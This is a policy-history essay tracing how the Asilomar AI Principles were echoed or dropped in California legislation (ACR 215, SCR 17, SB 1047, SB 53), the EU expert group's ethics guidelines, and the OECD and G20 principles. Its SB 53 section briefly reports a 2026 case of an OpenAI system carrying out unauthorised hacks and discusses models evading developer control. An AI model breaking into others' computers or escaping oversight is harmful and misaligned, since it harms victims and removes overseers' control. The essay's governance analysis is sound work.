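|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | The 23 Asilomar AI Principles | The same 23 | Five from the White House Blueprint |
| Result | Adopted by both houses | Assembly only | Adopted by both houses |
| Commitment | "Support" for them as guiding values | The same | "Examining and implementing" them in legislation |
| Catastrophic or existential risk | Named in principle 21 | Named in principle 21 | Not mentioned |

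The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) illustrates them with cases such as a hospital model for predicting sepsis that performed worse than its makers claimed, and a patient denied pain medication because software had confused her records with her dog's. The Blueprint applies only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. The committee interprets this as covering a chatbot that helps a doctor make a diagnosis, but not the same chatbot when it helps with a homework essay. A framework based on uses has no obvious place for a danger that comes from a model's general capabilities.

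SCR 17 doesn't mention catastrophic risk because of how it was drafted, not because legislators decided to leave it out. In January 2023, Dodd's office gave ChatGPT the White House's summary of the Blueprint and asked for a resolution based on it. ChatGPT kept to the summary, and no draft contained a warning.

SCR 17 goes further than ACR 215 in one respect. In 2018 the Legislature expressed support for the Asilomar principles, while in 2023 it committed itself to putting the Blueprint's principles into its own legislation. The commitment is not enforceable.

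### Whether the endorsement shaped the bills on catastrophic risk

Six months later, in February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, California's first major attempt to legislate on extreme risks. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, pay for annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

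In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed that September. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was aimed at accidents, cybercrime and other "catastrophic outcomes", and that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry.

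The legislative findings of SB 1047 and SB 53 cite neither ACR 215 nor the Asilomar principles. California's legislators use findings to explain why a law is needed, so these would be the natural place to acknowledge the resolution if it had guided the bills. SB 1047 also used "critical harm" rather than "catastrophic risk" as its main term.

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, and credited them to the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened. Wiener had almost certainly endorsed principle 21 in 2018, when he was a senator and 39 of the 40 senators voted for ACR 215, but there is no sign that he borrowed from it for SB 53.

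The definitions point the same way. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
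- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Under principle 21, effort should be proportionate to expected impact, with no threshold or list like those in SB 53, so the two can rank the same risks differently. Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected deaths are 6 for the first model and 8,000 for the second, so the second warrants far more planning under principle 21. Under SB 53, the first is clearly a catastrophic risk if the accident takes one of the listed forms, but the second might not count, because a company could argue that a one-in-a-million chance is not material.

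SB 53 also puts every risk above its threshold in one category, from an incident that kills 51 people to the end of humanity, and its definition doesn't use the word "existential". This makes sense for a statute, because companies and courts can count deaths and dollars but would struggle to agree on an expected impact. As a result, SB 53 shares only the word "catastrophic" and a general concern with principle 21. By 2025 "catastrophic risk" was a common term in AI policy, so Wiener could have taken it from many sources other than the 2018 resolution.

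The third form of incident, a model evading control, is closer to the longer-term principles. The statute covers loss of control as a way a model could cause deaths or damage, while principle 22 calls for strict controls on self-improving or self-replicating systems before any harm occurs.

### SB 53 in 2026

After an OpenAI system carried out hacks in 2026, Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not applied and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk can leave such gaps. A developer should worry if its system breaks into other people's computers, but the risk is not catastrophic under the statute unless it reaches more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

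On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order that, according to Moses, directed state agencies to speed up two new laws on AI audits and to recommend policies on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier had also included shutdown ability and outside audits. The recommendations were due on 16 November and were not yet public when Moses wrote that day.

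Neither of the two audit laws requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-recognised auditors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Moses concluded that no California law yet set a safety standard that a frontier model had to meet before release. So the state requires developers to disclose their plans for mitigating catastrophic risk but has no rule on how much mitigation is enough, which is the question principle 21 is meant to answer.

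AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi argued that how California carries out the law would affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The law also faces federal opposition. According to Moses, a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting California's AI laws.

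By early December 2026, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* had reported a proposal to impose "speed limits" on AI development. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, one of the two officials behind the proposal, was among the 73 sponsors of ACR 215 as an Assembly member in 2018.

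## The EU guidelines on trustworthy AI, 2018–2019

The European Union's advisers worked from a summary that merged the Asilomar AI Principles with five other lists, whereas the California Legislature copied the principles whole. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. The group's draft of December 2018 contained a passage on self-improving AI, artificial consciousness and very unlikely disasters. The final guidelines of April 2019 have a shorter passage near the end that leaves out self-improvement. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, blamed industry for weakening the guidelines, but the only two people named in reports as objecting to the long-term passage were academics.

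### From 23 principles to five

The Commission already had a standing body of ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which is independent and has existed since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2018 the group completed its statement *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), which named the Asilomar list among the leading initiatives for responsible AI. But the group derived its own nine principles from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and none of them is about self-improvement or superintelligence. Its safety principle covers harm to users and surroundings, resistance to hacking, and people's emotional safety when they deal with machines. The closest the group came to Asilomar's principle 21 was a general call for risk awareness and precaution.

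The AI4People project, a European initiative led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then combined the statement with the Asilomar principles and four other documents. In *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, a forerunner to the project's main paper, Cowls and Floridi had treated AI's major impact as settled and asked who would feel it, how, where and when. For the main paper, Floridi and colleagues sorted the contents of the six documents under four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it.

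"AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society" places Asilomar's warnings about an arms race, self-improvement and capability limits under non-maleficence, alongside privacy and security, as examples of misuse to avoid. It then considers whether the duty to do no harm falls on the people who build AI or on the technology, and concludes that the aim is to prevent harm from either.

This is a reasonable way to organise 47 principles, but the warnings remain only in the explanation. Someone who reads only "do no harm" would not learn that self-improving systems need special controls.

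The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took its five principles from AI4People. Section 4 of the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) credits AI4People with all five, and a footnote lists the Asilomar AI Principles first among AI4People's sources. The draft therefore documents an indirect borrowing from Asilomar. Under "do no harm", however, it discusses discrimination, privacy, ideological polarisation, vulnerable people and the environment, and omits all three Asilomar warnings that AI4People had included under that principle.

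Two of the three subjects appear a few pages later, in a section on "critical concerns". The arms race is mentioned in a passage on lethal autonomous weapons, and self-improvement in one called "Potential longer-term concerns".

Several members of the group could have introduced these subjects directly. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the Asilomar conference and co-written the AI4People paper. Neither is on record as having drafted the passage.

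### The passage in the December draft

The members began the passage on longer-term concerns by saying that it had been "highly controversial" among them and that they had not agreed on how worrying its subjects were. They placed a similar notice at the start of the whole section on critical concerns, but described those discussions only as "lively". They asked for public comments in both places.

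The guidelines state that current AI works only in particular domains and needs human experts to set its targets. They also raise longer-term concerns that are "by their very nature speculative". The probability of harm may be very low, but the harm could in some cases be very high. The guidelines therefore recommend considering these cases in risk assessments and call for people to "invest resources" in reducing the uncertainty about them.

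The members gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that may have subjective experience. It could create large amounts of suffering, and people might have to grant such systems rights. The members noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build it.
- Artificial moral agents, which reach their own moral judgements and act on them. They could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
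- "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving" AGI, which could build a more powerful successor to itself. It "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guarantees that goals stay the same through repeated redesign.

The third example is the closest match to an Asilomar principle in any of the EU documents. Like the example, Principle 22 concerns systems that "recursively self-improve" and asks for safety measures. The expert group explained the danger better than the principle does, and excluded ordinary systems that improve by gathering experience. But it did not mention self-replication, as Principle 22 does, and it did not cite Asilomar at this point. The members clearly knew the Asilomar list, but the shared wording is weak evidence that they borrowed from it here, because "recursive self-improvement" was a standard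 term among people who wrote about advanced AI.

The other two examples have no counterpart among the 23 principles, none of which mentions consciousness. Metzinger is the more likely source, since he works on the philosophy of mind, the draft cites one of his articles a page earlier, and journalists later named him as one of the people behind the passage.

The draft's argument about low probability and high harm resembles principle 21's rule about expected impact. They differ on "black swans", which the draft defines as events so rare that perhaps nobody has observed one. The expert group concluded that scientists cannot compute the probability of such an event. Expected impact cannot be calculated without a probability, so principle 21 would give no answer for some of the risks it was mainly written to address. This may be why the expert group asked for research to reduce the uncertainty,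 rather than the planning and mitigation required by principle 21.

### What changed by April 2019

According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group presented its final text on 8 April, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft. The passage on longer-term concerns kept its title.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
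| Position | In chapter I, on ethical purpose | After all three chapters, in a section of examples |
| Self-improving AI | Named in the text and explained in a footnote | Absent |
| AGI | Named as part of the self-improvement example | Named in a footnote, without explanation |
| Artificial consciousness | Named in the text and explained in a footnote | Named in a footnote, without explanation |
| Superintelligence | Absent | Named in the same footnote |
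| Probability and harm | Possibly very low probability, possibly very high harm | High impact and present uncertainty |
| Black swans | Probability not computable | Probability open to very uncertain estimates |
| What to do | Keep in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Assess the subjects regularly |
| Disagreement | No agreement among members | Some see these as examples, many others as unrealistic |

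The group shortened the passage and moved it out of chapter I. The move matters because that chapter contained the principles from which the group derived its requirements for AI systems. In the final version, the long-term concerns come after the assessment list that companies are meant to use, and nothing in the list depends on them.

The new footnote is a compromise that favours the sceptics. In December the members had reported only that they disagreed, but in April they contrasted the view of "some" with that of "many others". Oddly, they also added superintelligence and "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The footnote lists both as things that do not exist and that many members thought never would.

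The biggest loss from the draft is its explanation of self-improvement, from which policymakers could learn how an AI system might drift away from human values even if its makers had done their work well. The final text mentions AGI but gives no reason to worry about it.

The final guidelines do keep the warning that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race. Concern about these weapons already had political backing, since the European Parliament had passed a resolution on them in September 2018, which the draft guidelines had expressly supported.

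The cut was smaller than press coverage suggested. The examples survive only in a footnote, but the paragraph above it is still there. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reported that the section had "disappeared completely", leaving only a hint in a footnote. Its quotation of the footnote also differs from the official text, for instance by using "strong AI" in place of AGI. The article first appeared in German, so the footnote was probably translated into German and then back into English.

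### Who objected to the passage

Drawing on interviews with Metzinger and other members, Klöver and Fanta reported that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, a specialist in AI ethics, had threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Both had co-written the AI4People paper, which had relayed Asilomar's warning about self-improvement only months before, though this did not mean they endorsed it.

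The article includes no reply from either of them and does not identify who described the threat. But the reported threat is consistent with Floridi's earlier writing. In a 2016 essay in Aeon magazine, he called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", and criticised people who worried about superintelligence for distracting others from real problems. Dan Weld had made much the same complaint about principle 19. The passage's survival in a reduced form also fits the report, since a footnote recording that many members found the examples unrealistic is the kind of compromise two sides reach when one has threatened to walk out.

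Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that these scenarios were very unlikely but that one should not ignore them, which is also the draft's argument.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger had worked together on some text towards the end of the group's work, "albeit unsuccessfully". He did not publish the text in that post or describe its subject, so the text can't be compared with the final wording.

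The public consultation is another possible cause. It closed on 1 February 2019, and according to slides that Metzinger (2019) presented at the European Parliament, the group met on 14 February to discuss a revised draft and seek consensus on chapters I and II. The long-term passage was then in chapter I, so the timing would be consistent with a cut in response to comments.

The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, objected to the draft's negative tone and wrote that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". The most obvious defenders of the passage on longer-term concerns were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But Avin and Belfield, who wrote the centre's *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, did not take up the invitation to comment on those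 concerns. They recommended measures against criminals and hostile states, such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), secure hardware and protection for whistleblowers. They also advised against talking about AI in terms of a "robot apocalypse".

The respondents may have thought that practical proposals would be more useful to the Commission, much as the Future of Life Institute asked for modest standards in California later that year. Two responses out of 500 are too few to show how opinion was divided, but they indicate that support for the passage was not assured, even from a centre with existential risk in its name.

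### The dispute over "red lines"

Metzinger's best-known complaint was about a different loss, that of the "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, to define them. Over several workshops, the two drew up a list that ruled out research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that pass as human.

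*Eine Frage der Ethik* (Hegemann, 2019) lists three further items: nobody should create artificial consciousness, AI systems should not make ethical decisions without human control, and experts should always be able to follow how a system reached a decision. The list therefore overlapped with the long-term passage. If the group had accepted it as written, an EU advisory document would have called for a ban on one kind of advanced AI, which goes further than any of the Asilomar principles.

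Writing in Der Tagesspiegel on the guidelines' release, Metzinger said that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, first asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. According to Metzinger, many industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on deleting "red lines" as well. The final text uses the phrase "critical concerns".

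That expression was already the heading of the relevant section in December 2018. The most important part of the change, from prohibitions to concerns, therefore came before the public consultation, so the 500 comments did not cause it.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, supported Metzinger's account. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had played down the risks of AI, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure that "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, and nobody involved is on record as denying the main point.

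In his slides, Metzinger divided the group into 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 from civil society, and counted only four philosophers. Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations with the companies and counted 26, exactly half the group. Metzinger also quoted the European Group on Ethics, which had warned a year earlier that letting industry or any other single group dominate the debate "risks excluding a wider set of societal interests".

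Metzinger overstated part of his case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The final guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to trade-offs, and he acknowledged in his own slides that there can be situations without an acceptable trade-off. But a red line would have identified products that companies may not build, which an absolute right to dignity does not do.

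The extracts from Metzinger's article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* include the claim that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". Haggstrom quotes a more accurate sentence from the article, which says that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed. In the same article, Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, but a compromise he was not proud of.

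Metzinger's explanation also fits the red lines better than it fits the long-term passage. Companies that sold facial recognition had an obvious reason to resist a ban on it, but none of them was selling self-improving AGI in 2019, and the reported objectors to the long-term passage were professors. Klöver and Fanta noted that Floridi, one of those professors, had recently been willing to advise Google on ethics, but his scepticism about superintelligence predated that. In *Geist aus der Flasche*, a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger still mainly blamed the industry representatives for stifling more serious ethical approaches.

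The Commission did not answer him directly. According to Hegemann, Roberto Viola, the director-general for digital policy, told reporters before the release that "we" had tried to make the guidelines as inclusive as possible. In its formal response, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Commission reported that stakeholders had generally welcomed the guidelines' practical nature.

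The argument continued in a law journal that summer. Smuha, the group's coordinator, set out its approach in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Molavi (2019) replied that the group was not diverse enough and that Europe needed effective red lines and law enforcement. By then the dispute was about present-day uses of AI.

### From guidelines to a legislative proposal

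The expert group published its policy and investment recommendations in June 2019. The members returned to some of the red lines, asking for a ban on mass scoring of individuals and an international moratorium on offensive autonomous weapons. They also advised against giving AI systems legal personality, an idea the European Parliament had raised in 2017 using the term "electronic persons".

One recommendation resembles principle 21. The group wanted regulation to become stricter as the probability or impact of a risk rises, with a precautionary approach where the threat is substantial or unacceptable. But European regulators had long used the same reasoning for chemicals and food, so the recommendation need not have come from Asilomar, and the group's examples were threats such as damage to the democratic process.

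The Commission's White Paper on AI followed in February 2020. The Commission later described it as "largely inspired" by the expert group's work, but the White Paper adopted only the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, not the longer-term concerns, and contains nothing on AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. It proposed to regulate an application as high-risk if both the sector and the particular use were likely to involve significant risks. A hospital's appointment software would not normally count as high-risk, although healthcare is a risky sector. A general-purpose system that might one day escape control belongs to no sector, so the test would not cover it, and California's use-based principles of 2023 left out such systems for the same reason.

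Members of the expert group were unhappy with the White Paper, but mainly for other reasons. Two months later, two of the group's ethicists reported in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that many members were disappointed, and summed up the paper as "Too vague, too soon". Researchers from Cambridge replied to the Commission again. Their *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) welcomed the effort and concentrated on high-risk applications, mandatory requirements and the checks a system should pass before sale.

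In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. The fate of Metzinger and Bergmann's list by then was mixed:

- The proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities.
- It prohibited live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.
- It required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- It left out military uses altogether, and so autonomous weapons.
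- It did not address artificial consciousness.

Although the group had refused to call it a red line, a prohibition could thus enter a legislative proposal within two years if it concerned something governments or companies were already doing. The proposal also made human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. It had no provisions on AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk, and legislators later added the rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models.

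Article 15 of the proposal contains a faint counterpart to self-improvement. It would require developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs. The Commission's concern there was biased results.

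## The OECD and G20 AI principles, 2019

The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were the first that governments agreed among themselves, and they contain nothing on AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them in May 2019, six weeks after the EU's expert group published its guidelines. In June the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China and Russia, adopted them almost word for word. OECD staff knew of the Asilomar AI Principles and listed them in a survey of existing guidelines. But the OECD text overlaps with Asilomar mainly on subjects that many other lists also covered, such as safety, privacy and accountability.

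### How the OECD drafted its principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes a short drafting history. In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group to work out the scope of the principles. The group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee then wrote a draft based on the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it at the OECD Council on 22 May, and 42 governments signed up that day.

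Most members of the expert group represented governments, according to the OECD's list of participants. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that would turn its work into a legal text. Other members came from technology companies, trade unions, universities and privacy organisations. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind took part as invited experts, and the heads of both companies had attended the Asilomar conference. The list includes nobody representing the Future of Life Institute.

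### Absent, not removed

The OECD later published the group's deliberations as *Scoping the OECD AI principles*. The OECD's summary of the paper mentions two results: a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of a system's life. The summary doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk, but it is too short to rule out that someone raised them in a meeting.

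The 2019 definition of an AI system gives a better idea of what the group had in mind. It covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This leaves little room for a misaligned system, which pursues objectives that nobody intended. *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a background book the OECD published in June 2019, has a similar focus and describes its subject as AI "in the present and near-term".

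Another participant, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), reported on the first meeting, held on 24 and 25 September 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It expected the principles to cover democratic and social values, operating requirements for AI systems and policy advice. Its own priorities were jobs, collective bargaining, data quality and keeping humans "in command".

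The closest thing to a proposal on loss of control came from EPIC, a privacy organisation. EPIC (2018) reported that its president, Marc Rotenberg, who sat on the expert group, had urged OECD countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines for AI, backed by more than 200 experts and 50 non-governmental organisations. One guideline requires an institution to shut down an AI system if people can no longer control it, a duty that the OECD's 2019 principles do not include.

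Unlike the European Parliament's resolution, the OECD principles have no known draft that mentions AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk, so such language was absent and there is no evidence that anyone removed it. EPIC's guideline was part of a rival list that the OECD chose not to endorse, so leaving it out was not a cut to the OECD's own text.

### What the G20 kept

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, and attached the G20 AI Principles to their statement. They listed the challenges AI might bring as changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need to build skills (G20, 2019). Later that month, G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit and described them as "non-binding".

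The G20 ministers copied the OECD's five principles and five policy recommendations with hardly any change beyond American spelling. They even kept the commitment to "democratic values", in a text that China and Russia accepted. But the G20 "supports" the principles and only "takes note of" the recommendations, which cover research funding, skills and international cooperation. The ministers also left out the OECD's recitals and definitions. One recital acknowledges that the nature of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee", which is about as close as the OECD came to Asilomar's principle on capability caution.

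### The 23 principles compared

The table below grades how far the OECD Recommendation of May 2019 and the EU guidelines of April 2019 cover each Asilomar principle. "In substance" means a provision asks for roughly the same thing, even if in more general terms. "Weakened" means the provision is narrower or vaguer, applies to someone else, or appears only in introductory text. A principle counts as absent if the text has nothing beyond a general wish for AI to do good. The numbers in the second column are OECD clause numbers.

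| Asilomar principle | OECD | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research should aim at beneficial AI | In substance: 1.1, 2.1(a) | In substance: AI as a means to human flourishing |
| 2. Funding for research on beneficial use | In substance: 2.1(a) | Weakened: encourages research, without funding |
| 3. Exchange between researchers and policymakers | Weakened: 2.5(b), initiatives with many stakeholders | Weakened: stakeholder dialogue |
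| 4. Cooperation and trust among developers | Weakened: 2.2, 2.5(b), sharing knowledge | Absent |
| 5. No race that cuts corners on safety | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Safety throughout operation | In substance: 1.4(a) | In substance: technical robustness and safety |
| 7. Finding out why a system caused harm | In substance: 1.4(b) | In substance: traceability |
| 8. Explanations for AI in court decisions | Weakened: 1.3, a general right to challenge outcomes | In substance: explainability, auditability |
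| 9. Responsibility of designers and builders | In substance: 1.5 | In substance: accountability |
| 10. Alignment with human values | Weakened: 1.2(a), a duty on people | Weakened: ethics "by design" |
| 11. Dignity, rights, freedoms, diversity | In substance: 1.2(a) | In substance: fundamental rights |
| 12. Control over one's own data | Weakened: 1.2(a), privacy as one value in a list | In substance: privacy and data governance |
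| 13. Data use must not curtail liberty | Weakened: 1.2(a), freedom as one value in a list | In substance: limits on tracking individuals |
| 14. Benefit to as many people as possible | In substance: 1.1 | In substance: access for all, social well-being |
| 15. Broadly shared prosperity | In substance: 2.4(c) | Weakened: fair distribution of benefits and costs |
| 16. Humans choose what to delegate | Weakened: 1.2(b) | In substance: human agency and oversight |
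| 17. No subversion of civic processes | Weakened: 1.2(a), democratic values | In substance: society and democracy |
| 18. No arms race in autonomous weapons | Absent | In substance: critical concerns |
| 19. No strong assumptions about AI's limits | Weakened: recital on unforeseeable applications | Weakened: longer-term concerns |
| 20. Care to match a profound change | Weakened: recital on "far-reaching" effects | Weakened: introduction |
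| 21. Planning for catastrophic and existential risks | Weakened: 1.4(c), risk management in general | Weakened: safety measures scaled to the risk |
| 22. Strict control of self-improving AI | Absent | Absent, though in the 2018 draft |
| 23. Superintelligence only for the common good | Absent | Absent |

Counted by group, the results are:

| Group | OECD | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues (1–5) | 2 in substance, 2 weakened, 1 absent | 1 in substance, 2 weakened, 2 absent |
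| Ethics and values (6–18) | 6 in substance, 6 weakened, 1 absent | 11 in substance, 2 weakened |
| Longer-term issues (19–23) | 3 weakened, 2 absent | 3 weakened, 2 absent |
| All 23 | 8 in substance, 11 weakened, 4 absent | 12 in substance, 7 weakened, 4 absent |

The EU guidelines score higher mainly because they are much longer, which leaves room to cover elections, surveillance and weapons separately. The OECD put its principles into five short articles. But neither text contains any of the longer-term principles in substance, so length cannot fully explain their absence.

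### The doubtful grades

Another reader could grade several of these principles one step higher or lower. The three "weakened" grades for the OECD in the longer-term group are the most generous. Two of them rest on recitals that the G20 dropped, so the G20 text has one "weakened" and four "absent" grades in that group. The third is for principle 21, where the OECD asks for risk management but does not mention catastrophe.

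Under Asilomar Principle 6, AI systems should be safe and secure "throughout their operational lifetime", while the OECD asks for this "throughout their entire lifecycle". The OECD's phrase covers more time, because its lifecycle begins with design and data collection and continues through testing, deployment and monitoring, whereas an operational lifetime begins when the system is put to use. The Asilomar principle is stricter about verification, since systems should be "verifiably" safe where this is feasible. The OECD includes verification as a stage in the lifecycle but doesn't require proof of safety.

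**Shared benefit.** Under the OECD's clause 2.4(c), the benefits of AI should be "broadly and fairly shared", and under principle 15, prosperity should be "shared broadly". The wording is one of the closest matches in the table. But the OECD's clause is addressed to governments and ends a recommendation about workers and job quality, while principle 15 concerns all of humanity. Anyone who reads the clause as labour policy would grade it as weakened. The clause is also among the recommendations that the G20 only took note of.

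Asilomar principle 5, "Race Avoidance", calls for cooperation between the teams that develop AI, while the OECD calls for governments to cooperate in promoting its own principles. The OECD takes nearly the opposite approach to companies, since it wants to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This could work when buyers notice a product's faults, because they can switch to a competitor. It works less well when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as it would in a large-scale disaster.

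Asilomar Principle 10, on alignment, concerns the goals and behaviour of the AI system. The OECD asks "AI actors", the people and organisations that build or run a system, to respect human rights and democratic values. A company could follow this conscientiously and still build a misaligned system.

Under Asilomar Principle 16, delegating decisions to AI should serve "human-chosen objectives", a phrase very close to the OECD's "human-defined objectives". The Asilomar list presents this as something developers and users should bring about, while the OECD text assumes it by making it part of the definition of an AI system.

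The EU guidelines say that AI should serve "the common good", which is also the title of Asilomar principle 23. Neither the EU guidelines nor the OECD principles include that principle's rule against developing superintelligence for one state or organisation.

### Why a match does not prove borrowing

Nineteen of the 23 Asilomar principles have at least a weakened counterpart in the OECD text, which might suggest that the OECD used them as a model. Its staff certainly knew of the list. *AI policies and initiatives*, a chapter of the OECD's June 2019 book, describes the Asilomar principles as covering AI "in the near and longer term". Parts of the chapter must date from 2018, since they call Japan's 2019 G20 presidency "upcoming", and the expert group was at work during the last months of 2018.

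The Asilomar principles are one of 26 entries in the chapter's table of guidelines. The others include documents from Google, Intel, the Japanese government, a global trade union federation and the European Group on Ethics, as well as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. The OECD drew a list of common themes from these documents: human values, non-discrimination, control, privacy, safety, skills, transparency, accountability, public dialogue and measurement. The list does not include long-term or catastrophic risk. Themes that many of the documents shared had a good chance of reaching the OECD's principles, but nobody can tell which document supplied them.

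Several provisions also have a better-documented source than Asilomar. The idea of a lifecycle came from one of the expert group's subgroups, moderated by Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA. The Recommendation cites the OECD's own earlier standards on privacy and on managing digital security risks. Japan's communications ministry had published draft AI guidelines "for international discussions" in 2017, and one of its officials contributed to the expert group. The European Commission had two members in the group, and the EU's draft guidelines of December 2018 already used the OECD's central term, "trustworthy AI", which does not appear in the Asilomar list.

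The OECD text contains neither the expected-impact rule in Asilomar principle 21 nor the controls on self-improvement in principle 22, which would have been better evidence of borrowing. Its best match on a less common subject is clause 2.1(a), on funding research into technical problems and "social, legal and ethical implications". This resembles principle 2, on funding work in computer science, economics, law and ethics. But research funders had paid for studies of such implications since the 1990s, when the Human Genome Project had its own programme on them.

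The OECD therefore knew the Asilomar principles and shared many of their concerns, but there is no evidence that it took any particular provision from them.

### What the OECD's safety principle covers

Clause 1.4(a) of the OECD Recommendation requires AI systems to function appropriately and not pose "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or "other adverse conditions". For a self-driving car, normal use would include a trip on a dry motorway. Foreseeable misuse would include a driver trusting the car enough to fall asleep, and adverse conditions might include snow or an attack by hackers. Clause 1.4(b) requires records for tracing what went wrong, and 1.4(c) calls on companies and other AI actors to manage risks such as privacy, security, safety and bias at each stage of the lifecycle.

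Governments seem to have read the clause in much the same way. In a report to ministers five years later, the OECD (2024) listed how countries had put the safety principle into practice. All of its examples of laws that prevent unreasonable safety risks were about self-driving cars, and they came from Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom.

Principle 21 goes further than the OECD's clause. It singles out catastrophic and existential risks, while the OECD's clause has no category for harm on a very large scale. It also ties effort to expected impact. A kitchen robot that sometimes burns its owner and a model that might help someone start a pandemic may both pose an unreasonable risk, but the OECD's clause does not require developers to do far more work on the second danger than the first. It does allow for that distinction, since a sensible regulator would probably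 consider severity when judging what is "unreasonable".

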